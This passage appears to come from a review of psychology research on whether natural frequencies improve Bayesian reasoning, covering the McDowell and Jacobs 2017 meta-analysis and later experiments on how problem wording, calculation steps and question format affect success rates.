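Gigerenzer and Hoffrage were right about what they had written in 1995, and their analysis predicts most of the results that critics held against them. It explains the effect of the question less well. The equation for Pierre's infection is the same whether the question has one step or two, yet the share of correct answers rose from 8% with one step to 43% with two. The analysis has a similar problem with the diagram with circles, which left the numbers in the text unchanged. The nested sets account can explain both results, because it holds that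 people must first notice which groups to compare.

### Whether frequencies add anything

In their response to the replies, Barbey and Sloman noted "a surprising degree of consensus" that people do better when they can see how the groups are related. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's own explanation also depends on these relations, so few researchers now dispute that the organisation of the information accounts for most of the improvement. They still disagree about whether giving counts of people, rather than chances for one person, helps further.

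Gary Brase, a psychologist who supports the ecological rationality account, asked people how they had understood the chances. Problems stated in chances were easier than ordinary probability problems, but problems stated in clearly worded natural frequencies were easier still. Barton, Mousavi and Stevens report that many of his participants interpreted the chances as frequencies, despite instructions not to, and that these people solved more problems than those who thought of the chances as probabilities. The success of chances in Girotto and Gonzalez's experiment may therefore have depended on readers who turned them back into counts.

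But Brase's participants chose their own interpretation, so the better reasoners may have been more likely to think in counts. Most of the students who solved Cosmides and Tooby's percentage problem had also imagined a population without prompting. People may also do worse with chances than with frequencies because the odd wording of chances makes it harder to recognise that the problem is about sets.

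Girotto and Gonzalez replied that frequency wording is ambiguous too. In the 1995 problem, 8 of every 10 women with breast cancer "will get" a positive mammogram. This is a prediction, so a reader could take it to mean that each woman has 8 chances in 10. Some answers that researchers credit to natural frequencies might therefore come from people who were thinking about chances.

Pictures offer another way to test whether counting has a special role. Brase expected drawings of separate people or objects to help most, because they resemble the individual cases from which people have always learned frequencies. In his experiments, a diagram like a roulette wheel helped a little, but abstract icons and small pictures both helped much more.

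In two experiments that Fenwick and colleagues review, a group led by Miroslav Sirota kept the type of diagram the same and varied how realistic the icons were. More realistic icons did not improve reasoning. In one experiment, the data were 2.91 times as likely if realism made no difference as if it did. In the other, they were 13.16 times as likely. By the usual conventions for these ratios, called Bayes factors, the first is weak evidence and the second is strong. Diagrams helped only when they clarified a relation between the groups that the text had left unclear.

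The Bayes factors are evidence against the idea that an icon must look like a person, but they are weaker evidence about whether counting matters, because plain shapes are as easy to count as human figures. Cosmides and Tooby's most successful condition used a grid of blank squares. A stronger test would compare diagrams that show the same subsets with and without separate units to count, and Brase's roulette wheel comes closer to this.

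Barbey and Sloman also used an earlier study by Brase to argue that frequencies have no special advantage. People in that study rated the clarity of statistics on a five-point scale, and gave frequencies and percentages almost the same average rating, 3.98 and 3.89. Brase objected that the frequencies were isolated figures, such as one in every 100 Americans catching a virus, and therefore not natural frequencies. He added that Barbey and Sloman had left out the true single-event probabilities, which people had found less clear. Keren, van Rooij and Schul, in *Commentary on Barbey & Sloman (2007)*, doubted that people can judge how efficiently their own minds process a format. They thought visible subsets might still help just by making the calculation easier, and that both accounts might be indefensible.

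### Whether evolution explains the effect

By this point, the evolutionary explanation had become less central even for its supporters. In their 2007 reply, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage stated that their 1995 predictions did not follow from the general argument about human history, which had served as a framework for finding good questions.

Barbey and Sloman tested Cosmides and Tooby's stronger hypothesis against a 1999 study by Griffin and Buehler, who returned to the problem of the engineers and lawyers. Bayes' theorem has a form in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

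posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds, which express the base rate, by the likelihood ratio, which expresses how strongly the personality sketch favours one profession. In logarithms, the two terms are added with equal weight. When Griffin and Buehler asked for answers as frequencies, people gave the base rate a weight of 0.62 and the sketch only 0.39. They used the base rate but did not combine it with the evidence as the theorem requires. Participants had to judge for themselves how much each sketch resembled an engineer, so we can infer little from this result about problems in which all the counts are given.

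Evans and Elqayam found it plausible that humans and other animals have evolved ways of tracking frequencies in their surroundings, but implausible that people would apply them to word problems with printed totals. Butterworth, who studies how the brain handles numbers, offered a different evolutionary argument in *Why frequencies are natural* (2007). Infants can tell small sets apart by the number of things in them, and monkeys use a corresponding part of the brain for the task. Fractions and rates are much harder to learn, and some children think that 1/56 is smaller than 1/75 because 56 is smaller than 75. On this view, whole numbers make a problem easier whatever calculation it requires. But problems stated in chances also use whole numbers, so Butterworth's argument does not explain why frequencies should do better than chances.

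Young children can also revise a judgment about a single event. Girotto and Gonzalez describe a bag with four round chips, all black, and four square ones, of which three are white and one is black. Children bet on the colour of the chip the experimenter will draw, and most choose black, which is the better bet because five of the eight chips are black. The experimenter then draws a chip, hides it in her hand and tells them that it is square. From the age of about five, children correctly switch to white. They have never seen a series of draws, so they must be reasoning about the possibilities in the bag. This shows that children's reasoning about chance is not limited to frequencies they have observed, though it doesn't rule out a role for evolution.

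If an automatic mechanism processes natural frequencies, careful thinkers should have little advantage on problems that use them. De Neys, in *Nested sets and base-rate neglect* (2007), proposed having people hold other information in memory while they solved the problems. The extra memory task should lower scores on natural-frequency problems if they require deliberate reasoning, but not if an automatic mechanism solves them.

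Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer (2013), in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, tested whether success on Bayesian problems was related to scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some supporters of the evolutionary account believe that the frequency mechanism works on whole, separate objects, so the researchers wrote some problems about whole objects and others about arbitrary parts of objects. Higher test scores predicted success equally well on both kinds. In another experiment, cognitive ability and a preference for analytical thinking predicted success with both natural frequencies and probabilities.

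Sirota and colleagues concluded that people solve these problems by deliberate analysis, which supports the nested sets account. Fenwick and colleagues explain that Brase interprets such findings differently. He thinks able people are better at turning a written problem into a form that suits the mind's evolved process for handling frequencies. If deliberate effort comes first and the evolved process follows, a link between ability and success cannot rule that process out.

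## The 2017 meta-analysis of 35 papers

By the end of 2015, psychologists had made more than a hundred direct comparisons between natural frequencies and the probability format. The share of people who solved a problem in natural frequencies ranged from 0% to 90% across groups, so it was unclear how large the facilitation effect usually is. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled these results statistically in a meta-analysis, *Natural Frequencies and Bayesian Reasoning*, and estimated how scores change with the design of the problem, the procedure and the kind of participant.

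McDowell and Jacobs searched three databases, followed up citations of the best-known papers, and asked for unpublished work on a mailing list for decision researchers. They included a paper only if it tested both formats. The set does not include Cosmides and Tooby's experiments, and McDowell and Jacobs class the counts in those experiments as normalised. The 35 papers cover 9,611 participants in 115 conditions. Most conditions supplied one result for each format, for a total of 226 results.

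When each person had solved many problems, McDowell and Jacobs averaged over the problems so that one student's fifteen answers did not count as fifteen people. They entered the 1995 results for the standard menu as 14 correct out of 30 with natural frequencies and 5 out of 30 with percentages.

### From proportions to log odds

A share of correct answers cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and many of the shares in this literature are close to 0%. The usual methods for pooling results assume that errors follow a bell curve, which has no such limits. McDowell and Jacobs therefore converted each share to a scale without limits. With the 1995 figures, the steps are:

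- Divide the number correct by the number incorrect to get the odds: 14/16 = 0.875 with natural frequencies and 5/25 = 0.2 with percentages.
- Take the natural logarithm of each: −0.13 and −1.61. On this scale 50% correct is zero, lower shares are negative and higher shares are positive.
- Subtract one from the other: −0.13 − (−1.61) = 1.48. This is the logarithm of the odds ratio, 0.875/0.2, or about 4.4.

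An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the formats are equally hard. The precision of each log odds depends on how many people answered correctly and incorrectly (its variance is 1/correct + 1/incorrect), and more precise results get more weight in the pooled estimate. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so where nobody in a group was right, McDowell and Jacobs added 0.5 to the counts.

McDowell and Jacobs kept both log odds from each experiment, where many meta-analysts would have kept only the odds ratio, because a ratio can change in misleading ways. Suppose that improving a problem raises scores from 50% to 60% with natural frequencies and from 10% to 20% with percentages. Both groups gain ten points, but the odds ratio falls from 9 to 6. Someone who saw only the ratio could not tell whether the change had helped people given percentages or harmed people given natural frequencies.

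Their model therefore has this form, with separate values for each format:

log odds of a correct answer = baseline + changes for the study's features + unexplained difference + sampling error

The features are twelve characteristics of a study, such as whether the problem came with a picture.

### What the 24% and 4% describe

The best-known result is that 24% of people answer correctly with natural frequencies (95% confidence interval 13% to 40%) and 4% with the probability format (1% to 14%). The odds of a correct answer are therefore 0.24/0.76 = 0.316 and 0.04/0.96 = 0.042, which gives an odds ratio of about 7.6. McDowell and Jacobs give 7.1, calculated from the unrounded percentages, with an interval from 4.4 to 11.6.

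Both percentages are baselines from the equation above. They apply to a study with none of the twelve features, in which each participant solves a single problem, in one format, with the standard menu and no picture, and is neither a university student nor a professional. Hardly any study fit this description, and 188 of the 226 results came from students or professionals. The plain average of all the results in the appendix is about 42% with natural frequencies and 15% with probabilities, and the medians are about 40% and 7%.

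Later writers often present the baselines as plain averages. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) wrote that "on average three quarters of participants" in the meta-analysis had failed with natural frequencies. Fenwick and colleagues give 4% and 24% as the general success rates. In *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, Cui, Lo and Liu (2023) wrote that "only 4% to 24% of students" solve Bayesian problems, although the baselines exclude university students, among other groups. For university students and other educated participants, the model gives about 7% with probabilities and 31% with natural frequencies.

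The lower figures are still useful, because a patient who reads one leaflet about one test is more like the baseline participant than like a Salzburg student with fifteen problems to practise on. But researchers have rarely studied the baseline situation, so the estimates have wide intervals.

### How far the studies differ

The highest score with natural frequencies was 18 out of 20, from students with good number skills who read a short version of their problem. At the other end, one person in a group of 50 was right, and in a group of 20 midwives nobody was. With probabilities, the scores ran from zero to 81%, and about a quarter of them were zeros. (The lowest scores appear as 1% or 2% in McDowell and Jacobs's charts because of the added half-person.)

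The twelve features account for only part of this spread. McDowell and Jacobs estimate that about three quarters of the remaining variation (76% with natural frequencies, 75% with probabilities) reflects real differences between studies, and that the rest is chance variation from small samples. Their figures imply that most studies with the baseline design would have true success rates between 7% and 57% with natural frequencies and between 1% and 14% with probabilities, so a single average is a poor guide to how many people will solve a particular problem.

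The advantage of natural frequencies varies less between studies than the scores do. By the same kind of calculation, the odds ratio would mostly lie between about 4 and 13. Studies that were unusually easy in one format were nearly always unusually easy in the other (the correlation between the unexplained differences is 0.90), so much of what differs between studies seems to affect both formats alike, as a difficult story or a less able group of participants would.

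### Which features change the scores

The table adds one feature at a time to the baseline study. McDowell and Jacobs calculated the odds ratios from unrounded figures.

| Feature | Natural frequencies | Probability format | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 24% | 4% | 7.1 |
| Visual aid | 47% | 26% | 2.5 |
| Short menu | 36% | 15% | 3.1 |
| Three hypotheses instead of two | 43% | 13% | 4.7 |
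| Several tests, or a test with more than two results | 20% | 2% | 11.4 |
| Frequency problem asks for a probability | 22% | 6% | 4.4 |
| Probability problem asks for a count | 23% | 2% | 12.4 |
| Probability problem describes groups, not one person | 26% | 6% | 5.5 |
| Probability problem states a population size | 24% | 4% | 7.1 |
| Strict scoring | 22% | 5% | 4.7 |
| Each person gets both formats | 37% | 3% | 16.2 |
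| One additional problem per person | 25% | 4% | 6.7 |
| Students or professionals | 31% | 7% | 6.0 |

Natural frequencies do better in every row, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio is always entirely above 1. The effects of the features are much less certain. Visual aids are the only feature for which the confidence interval excludes zero change in both formats.

The model adds the changes in log odds, so the percentage points in the table cannot be added directly. For students who also get a picture, the model gives about 56% with natural frequencies and 38% with probabilities.

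**Visual aids.** A picture raises the baseline score by 23 points with natural frequencies and by 22 points with probabilities. A probability problem with a picture is then about as easy as a natural frequency problem without one. But the picture multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about eight with probabilities, compared with about three with natural frequencies. This fits the idea that natural frequencies already provide part of a picture's benefit by showing which groups lie inside which. They don't provide all of it, since a picture still helps people who are given natural frequencies.

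The results behind the average vary widely. McDowell and Jacobs had to combine tables, tree diagrams, Venn diagrams, pictures and playing cards because there were too few studies of each. Eight of the 26 results came from a 2003 paper by Yamagishi, which used a problem about gemstones with a diagram like a roulette wheel. Between 60% and 81% of his participants solved the probability version. When Moro and colleagues gave people a gemstone problem in probabilities in 2011, with a diagram that did not show the groups' sizes, only 1 person in 21 solved it. Cui and colleagues covered 14 publications outside the meta-analysis and also found mixed results, but they did not calculate a new average.

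A **short menu** problem directly states how often the condition and the evidence occur together. This raises scores by 12 points with natural frequencies and 11 points with probabilities. The gain with natural frequencies may not be real, because its interval runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 47. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had predicted a benefit only for probabilities. McDowell and Jacobs suggest that readers who never see the base rate are less likely to divide by the wrong number.

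**More hypotheses or more tests.** Extra tests lower the scores slightly, as expected given the extra calculation, but few studies included them. A third hypothesis appears to raise the scores, but most of these results came from Yamagishi's gemstone problem, in which stones were clear, cracked or blurred. A machine kept every clear stone and rejected every cracked one, so the solver only had to compare the clear stones with the blurred ones that the machine kept. The numbers were also simple fractions such as one third and one half. The estimate therefore reflects an easy problem and is weak evidence of how a third possible diagnosis would affect scores in a medical one.

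Asking for the answer in a different format from the facts lowers the score by about 2 points, whether the facts are given as natural frequencies or as probabilities. This seems to conflict with Cosmides and Tooby, who found that changing the question mattered slightly more than changing the facts. But only 30 results in the meta-analysis involve such a mismatch, and the intervals are wide. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), presented at a conference and based on 30 papers, had reported that natural frequencies helped less when the problem asked for a frequency. The 2017 estimates point the other way, so this evidence is fragile. The main analysis also could not test the two-step question that worked so well for Girotto and Gonzalez.

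Telling readers that the probabilities refer to, say, 1,000 women makes no difference. Describing groups instead of one person raises scores by 2 points, in line with the small study in Konstanz. But scores on the matching natural frequency problems also rise by 2 points, although their wording does not change. McDowell and Jacobs think the researchers who described groups may have chosen easier problems.

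**Scoring and procedure.** In the pooled data, requiring correct written working, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage did, makes almost no difference to scores. This comparison does not show how scores depend on how close an answer must be to the correct number, because some of the studies without that requirement accepted only exact answers and others allowed errors of up to five percentage points.

Giving each person both formats has a larger effect. It adds 13 points with natural frequencies, subtracts about 1 with probabilities, and more than doubles the odds ratio. McDowell and Jacobs suspect that people carry over methods from one format to the other, but they could not check this because most researchers had varied the order of the problems. Practice also helps. Ten additional problems would add about 10 points with natural frequencies and 5 with probabilities, if each one helps as much as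 the last.

**Expertise.** Participants with more education do better by 7 points and 3 points, but either difference could be due to chance. The comparison is crude because McDowell and Jacobs grouped university students, physicians and business executives together as experts, and compared them with children, older adults and the general public. They counted obstetricians as experts but midwives as non-experts. We can learn little from an average over such groups about how medical training helps people interpret medical tests.

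### Payment, numeracy and chances

Too few studies reported on payment or numeracy to include these features in the main model, so McDowell and Jacobs analysed them separately, without adjusting for other differences between studies. The resulting scores are not comparable with those in the table above.

Without any payment, 41% of participants answer correctly with natural frequencies and 10% with probabilities. A fee or course credit for taking part changes little (38% and 11%). When payment depends on correct answers, the figures rise to 64% and 21%. The increase comes from only twelve results in two papers. Brase found that such payment helped mainly with natural frequencies, whereas Ferguson and Starmer found that it helped with both formats.

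For numeracy, meaning skill with basic numbers and proportions, there were 52 results.

| | Natural frequencies | Probability format | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low numeracy | 26% | 4% | 9.4 |
| High numeracy | 51% | 15% | 5.9 |

People with high numeracy do better in both formats, and there is no sign that natural frequencies help only them. The estimates are extremely rough, though. The interval for less numerate people with natural frequencies runs from 0% to 97%. Researchers mostly split each sample at its own median numeracy score, so a student classed as less numerate might have been above average in the general population. McDowell and Jacobs think this practice makes the effect of numeracy look smaller than it is.

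A third separate analysis tested whether natural frequencies help more than chances for one person when the numbers and subsets are the same. In the three papers that compared them, the pooled scores were 40% with natural frequencies and 19% with chances, an odds ratio of 2.8 (interval 1.5 to 5.2). This favours Brase's view that counts of people have some advantage of their own, which Girotto and Gonzalez's smaller samples could not show reliably. The evidence is still thin, because there are only seven comparisons and the model does not adjust for differences between the studies.

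### The test for publication bias

If journals prefer striking results, the published average will be too high. A common way to check for this is a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. Precise studies should lie close to the average, while imprecise ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with weak effects have gone unpublished, the wide end of the funnel will have a gap on the side where weak effects would appear.

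McDowell and Jacobs plotted the log odds ratios after adjusting for the twelve features. The plot looked largely symmetrical, but a formal test found more asymmetry than chance would easily produce (p = 0.008). Two very imprecise studies had found a smaller benefit than the model predicted, and no equally imprecise studies had found a larger benefit to balance them. Usually, the studies with smaller benefits are the ones missing. If imprecise studies with larger benefits exist but are missing from the pool, the true facilitation effect is larger than the estimate. McDowell and Jacobs expect the difference to be small because the asymmetry is slight. They could not correct for it because no suitable method existed for a model that treats two formats separately.

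The two outlying studies may not be a sign of publication bias, because a journal seems to have little reason to reject a small study for finding too large a benefit. As McDowell and Jacobs acknowledge, an asymmetrical funnel plot cannot prove that results are missing. The plot gives no reason to think that the effect is an artefact of selective publication. However, the mailing list produced only one unpublished paper, so there was little direct evidence about unpublished results.

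### A large later test

Fenwick and colleagues still took their success rates from this meta-analysis in August 2026. The most serious challenge to its average is *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024), which reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the United Kingdom, about half as many people as in all 35 papers together. Each person solved a medical screening problem, such as one about a genetic test for diabetes, and most of the problem texts came from earlier research.

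Three of the experiments compared natural frequencies in the standard wording with probabilities for one person. Across the three, 14 of 659 people (2.1%) answered correctly with natural frequencies and 15 of 673 (2.2%) with probabilities. Both percentages are far below 24%, and the combined results show no facilitation effect. People did slightly worse with natural frequencies in two of the experiments and slightly better in the third.

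Sirota and colleagues accepted only exact or correctly rounded answers, but this does not explain the low scores. In the first experiment, the correct answer was 95 out of 5,045, or 1.9%. With natural frequencies in the standard wording, 84 people gave an answer between 1% and 2%. Two of them were right, and 70 had repeated the base rate of 1%.

The results changed when the researchers rewrote the natural frequency text. The old version said that "4,950 out of every 9,900 such people" would test positive. The new version named the group each number belonged to and introduced the false positives with the words "In addition to those 95 people". In the same three experiments, 11% to 13% of people solved a rewritten version. Earlier researchers had worded their texts in many different ways, and Sirota and colleagues suggest that this could account for some of the variation McDowell and Jacobs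 could not explain.

The clearer wording alone could also explain the improvement, because the probability problems in these experiments kept their old text. Another experiment allows a fairer comparison because it used the clearer wording for both natural frequencies and normalised counts, which lack the base rate. With natural frequencies, 39 of 172 people (23%) answered correctly, compared with 7 of 164 (4%) with normalised counts. The odds ratio is 6.6, close to the 7.1 in the meta-analysis. With natural frequencies in the standard wording, 7 of 174 people (4%) answered correctly, no better than with the normalised counts.

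## Why most people still fail with natural frequencies

Most adults can do the short calculation that natural frequencies require. Yet Fenwick and colleagues put typical scores at only 20% to 50%, and members of the public often do worse. *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* (2024) reports three studies that used only natural frequencies, with success rates of 17.2%, 17.4% and 14.3%. The subject of the problem made less difference than the researchers had expected.

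### Turning counts back into percentages

People may fail because they never attempt the easy calculation. Weber and colleagues noticed in questionnaires from earlier experiments that some people had turned natural frequencies back into probabilities before they started. To find out how common this was, they asked 180 students at the University of Regensburg in Germany to write out their calculations for two problems. Most were training to teach mathematics. They had pocket calculators and no time limit, and spent about 25 minutes in total.

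In the first problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle pricks, and so do 190 of the 99,990 people who are not addicted. So 10 of the 200 people with fresh needle pricks (5%) are addicted. In the second problem, 100 of 10,000 drivers cause an accident. Of those 100 drivers, 55 are drunk, and so are 500 of the other 9,900. So 55 of the 555 drunk drivers (about 10%) cause an accident. Each student received one problem in percentages and the other in natural frequencies.

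Weber and colleagues wanted the students to choose freely how to calculate. Problems in natural frequencies usually end with "___ out of ___", which encourages readers to work with counts. They asked for a "proportion" instead, so a student could answer either 5% or 10 out of 200. The percentage versions mentioned a sample of 100,000 people or 10,000 drivers, so students could convert the percentages to counts if they wanted.

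Most students preferred probabilities. They converted 49% of the natural frequency problems into probabilities, but only 18% of the probability problems into natural frequencies. Their success depended heavily on this choice:

| Correct solutions, both problems combined | Calculated with natural frequencies | Calculated with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Problem given in natural frequencies | 61% | 9% |
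| Problem given in probabilities | 53% | 13% |

Students who converted counts into probabilities did no better than students who had been given probabilities. The overall success rate of about 36% for problems in natural frequencies therefore combines two very different groups: 51% of the solutions had a success rate of 61%, and the other 49% had a success rate of 9%. For problems in probabilities, the same calculation gives 20%.

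### A habit learned at school

Weber and colleagues think the students were following a habit. Psychologists use the German word *Einstellung* for the tendency to keep applying a familiar method when a simpler one would work. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out a given amount of water with three jars. He had shown them a complicated method that solved the first five problems. A much simpler method worked for the next five, but most people kept using the complicated one. Many could not solve the eighth problem because only the simple method worked there.

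German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities. Weber and colleagues found that Bavarian textbooks use natural frequencies less often as pupils advance. Many schoolbooks switch to probabilities even when an exercise gives counts. Students may also feel that counting people is not proper mathematics, which Weber and colleagues call a "phobia", since the two formats are mathematically equivalent. Their experiment could not show whether students considered probabilities the only method, the easiest one or the only one their teachers would accept. It also had no comparison group that had been taught differently, so the role of school remains a plausible guess.

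The students chose their own method, which limits what we can conclude from the table about cause and effect. A student who sees at once that the answer is 10 out of 200 has no reason to convert anything, while one who is lost may fall back on a half-remembered formula. If so, understanding the problem would lead students both to use counts and to answer correctly, and telling the others to use counts might not help them much.

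The classification method may also have widened the gap. When a solution contained both formats, the raters looked at how the student had worked out the total number of people with the evidence, such as needle pricks. They counted adding 10 and 190 as calculating with natural frequencies, but a student who does that has already found the difficult part of the solution.

General mathematical ability does not seem to explain the gap. The participants included 42 students training to teach at a Gymnasium, the academic German secondary school. They solved 50% of their problems, compared with 21% for everyone else, but used natural frequencies about as often (in 32% of their solutions, compared with 35%). Insight into the particular problem could still explain the gap. A better test would instruct a randomly chosen half of the students to calculate with counts.

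The 49% figure may also be specific to this experiment. The word "proportion" could have encouraged some students to think in percentages, and fewer might have converted the numbers if they had seen the usual "___ out of ___". Every student also had to draw a tree diagram for the first problem and was given one with the second. Some wrote probabilities along the branches of a diagram that contained only counts. Since every student worked with a diagram, Weber and colleagues could not tell whether the diagrams reminded students of the probability trees they had drawn at school.

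### The number of steps

The calculation may also be harder than it looks. Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, proposed that success depends on how many operations a solver has to carry out. They gave 234 students in Israel a mammography problem about 1,000 women, 10 of whom had cancer. Eight of those 10 tested positive, as did 92 of the 990 healthy women, so 8 of the 100 women who tested positive had cancer.

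Every student read four true statements about these women, all given as counts. Ayal and Beyth-Marom chose the statements so that the solution took between one and four steps. Half of the students then had to say how many of a new sample of 100 women with positive tests would have cancer.

| Steps | What the solver has to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relate the 8 women with cancer to the stated total of 100 positive tests | 55% |
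| 2 | First add 8 and 92 to get that total | 21% |
| 3 | Also subtract the 2 missed cancers from 10 to get the 8 | 23% |
| 4 | Also subtract the 898 negative tests from 990 to get the 92 | 10% |

The two-step version is essentially the usual natural frequency problem, and its 21% is close to the 24% that McDowell and Jacobs estimated for their baseline study. Each version had only about 30 readers, so the small differences in the table mean little. The drop from one step to two is much larger, and university students are unlikely to have had trouble adding 8 and 92.

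The correct answer was 8 in every version, and both the one-step and the two-step text included this number. But only the one-step text mentioned that 100 women had tested positive and that 92 of them were healthy. Readers of the two-step text had to realise that they needed the total number of women who tested positive before they could add it up. So the "steps" in this experiment include deciding what to calculate as well as calculating it.

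### Matching the question to the facts

The other half of the students had to give the probability that one woman with a positive test had cancer. With one step, 32% of them were correct, compared with 55% of those asked for a number of women. With more steps, the form of the question made no reliable difference.

Ayal and Beyth-Marom suspected that the benefit came from the match between the facts and the question, and that such a match should help just as much with percentages. They tested this on 166 students with a one-step problem about a device that detects dishonest insurance claims. Of the 200 people the device classified as dishonest, 150 had filed a valid claim, so the other 50, or 25%, had filed a fraudulent one.

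| Correct answers | Question asks for a number | Question asks for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Facts as counts | 37% | 20% |
| Facts as percentages | 10% | 33% |

When the facts and question matched, 35% of the students answered correctly, compared with 15% when they did not match. The average time was 71 seconds with a match and 95 seconds without one. Counts had no clear advantage over percentages when the question matched the facts.

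In another of their experiments, 130 business students in the United States were given the one-step mammography problem in percentages. About 69% solved it when the question asked for a probability, and about 51% when it asked for a number of women. The text stated that a woman with a positive test had a 92% chance of not having cancer, so the students only had to subtract 92 from 100. This is hardly Bayesian reasoning, because they could ignore the base rate and the hit rate. But it shows that people can work with a percentage that describes women who test positive. The usual problem instead gives percentages of women with cancer and of women without it.

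McDowell and Jacobs found that a mismatch between facts and question lowered scores by only about two points. The results from Israel suggest that a mismatch matters mainly when a problem has just one step. This could explain the small drop, since the earlier steps already cause most people to fail ordinary problems.

Counts may be a disadvantage when the question concerns a group of a different size. In a further experiment, Ayal and Beyth-Marom asked about a new sample of either 100 or 25 women with positive tests. When the sample was 100 women, 14 of 23 students (61%) gave the correct answer, 8. When it was 25, only 7 of 20 (35%) gave the correct answer, 2. A probability of 8% applies to a sample of any size, and students who had to give a probability did about equally well in both cases (50% and 56%). However, the groups of students were very small, and the drop in correct counts was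 only just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.0455).

### The same sum with two different questions

Johnson and Tubau, in *Structural mapping in statistical word problems*, separated the arithmetic from the work of deciding what to calculate. They gave 310 undergraduates in Barcelona a problem about a virus test. Of 100 people, 20 were infected, and 16 of these tested positive. Of the 80 who were not infected, 24 also tested positive.

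Some students had to say how many of all the people tested positive, which is 16 + 24, or 40 out of 100. Others had to answer the Bayesian question of how many of the people who tested positive were infected, which is 16 out of those 40. Both questions require only the addition of 16 and 24. Almost everyone solved the first, but at most 61% solved the second.

Johnson and Tubau explain the difference by whether each group serves as the part or the whole. The text always presents the people who test positive as part of a larger group, as 16 of the 20 infected people and 24 of the 80 uninfected people. The first question also treats them as a part, this time of all 100 people. In the Bayesian question, they are the whole and the infected people among them are the part, so the solver has to add 16 and 24 to get the whole. Someone who answers "16 out of 20" has the right numerator but has kept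 the text's denominator.

This adds to the nested sets account, because students could see the groups well enough to count the positive tests and still get the Bayesian question wrong. In a second experiment, 123 students answered the easy question and then immediately the Bayesian one. Nearly all worked out that 40 people had tested positive, yet 20% or 41% got the Bayesian question wrong, mostly because they did not use those 40 people as the denominator.

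Those two percentages come from two versions of the question. Many Bayesian problems describe one group of people and then ask about a new, similar group, as the problems from 1995 did. Johnson and Tubau compared this with a question about the people already described:

| Correct answers to the Bayesian question | New, similar group | People already described |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian question alone | 36% | 61% |
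| After the question about all positive tests | 59% | 80% |

When the question was about a new group, students often used the original total of 100 as the denominator. When it was about the people in the text, the most common error was to give the hit rate. Almost all the students answered exactly 40 out of 100 to the easy question, even when it was about new people, so they did not seem to be estimating loosely to allow for differences between the groups.

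### Rewording the Down syndrome problem

If people mainly have trouble working out which groups to compare, the wording of the text should matter a great deal. Weber and colleagues' results with students in Regensburg hint that it does. With natural frequencies, the students solved the heroin problem in 51% of cases and the accident problem in only 22%. With probabilities, the figures were 22% and 19%, so natural frequencies barely helped with the accident problem. Weber and colleagues blamed its question, which had two relative clauses, while the heroin question had one. The two problems also used different numbers, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the grammar.

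Shorter texts also seem to help. In their review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015), Johnson and Tubau describe an earlier experiment in which they simplified the wording. With natural frequencies, skill with numbers was related to success on the long version but not the short one. With probabilities, only students who were better with numbers benefited from the simpler text.

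Sirota and colleagues tested the effect of wording with many more people. One of their problems was about a scan that measures a fold of skin on the neck of a fetus. Both versions of it contained the same natural frequencies:

| | Standard wording | Improved wording |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 15 of every 10,000 pregnant women carry a child with Down syndrome. | The same sentence. |
| True positives | A woman carrying such a child will not necessarily test positive. Of every 15 "such women", 12 do. | 12 women test positive out of the 15 who carry a child with Down syndrome. |
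| False positives | A woman whose child does not have the syndrome may still test positive. Of every 9,985 "such women", 799 do. | In addition to those 12, 799 women test positive out of the remaining 9,985, whose child does not have the syndrome. |
| Question | In a new sample of women who tested positive, how many have a child with Down syndrome? | In the new sample, how many women have a child with Down syndrome out of those who tested positive? |

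The correct answer is 12 out of 811, or 1.5%. The improved version places each number next to the group it describes and includes the phrase "in addition" as a hint to add the 799 to the 12. The question also lists the groups in the order the reader has to fill them in.

The improved wording raised the share of correct answers in all seven experiments:

| Experiment and problem | Probabilities for one person | Natural frequencies, standard wording | Natural frequencies, improved wording |
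|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diabetes | 3.4% | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| 2. Diabetes | Not tested | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| 3. Diabetes | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.3% |
| 4. Down syndrome | Not tested | 1.5% | 27.6% |
| 5. Down syndrome | Not tested | 1.9% | 21.1% |
| 6. Down syndrome, simpler numbers | Not tested | 4.0% | 22.7% |
| 7. Unnamed genetic illness | 0.5% | 4.0% | 13.4% |

The improved wording raised the share of correct answers by an average of 14.6 percentage points. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 10.6 (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 20.1), a ratio that is high partly because the odds with the standard wording were close to zero. Even with the improved wording, between 72% and 90% of people failed. Sirota and colleagues therefore suggest that the simplest approach would be to give patients the posterior probability and explain where it comes from, instead of asking them to calculate it.

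### Which changes helped

In the fifth experiment, Sirota and colleagues reworded the question and the description of the test results, separately and together. With the standard wording of both, 1.9% of people answered correctly. The new question alone raised this to 6.0%, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. The new description alone raised it to 11.2%, and the two together raised it to 21.1%. Most of the benefit came from the description, but the new question may help people who already have a clear description.

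After the word problem, the same 849 people had to work out "12 out of (12 + 799)". On this sum, 87% were correct, compared with 10% on the word problem across all the wordings. So poor addition or inattention can explain only a few of the errors. However, people didn't have to do the difficult part of the word problem, which was picking out the two relevant numbers and putting them in the right places.

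The second experiment kept the standard wording but asked about the people already described, as Johnson and Tubau had done. This made little difference, with 3.1% of answers correct, compared with 1.9% when the question was about a new sample. Johnson and Tubau's students had gained 25 points from the same change, but they had also read a much shorter text with easier numbers. A better question may not have helped British adults who could not follow the description of the test.

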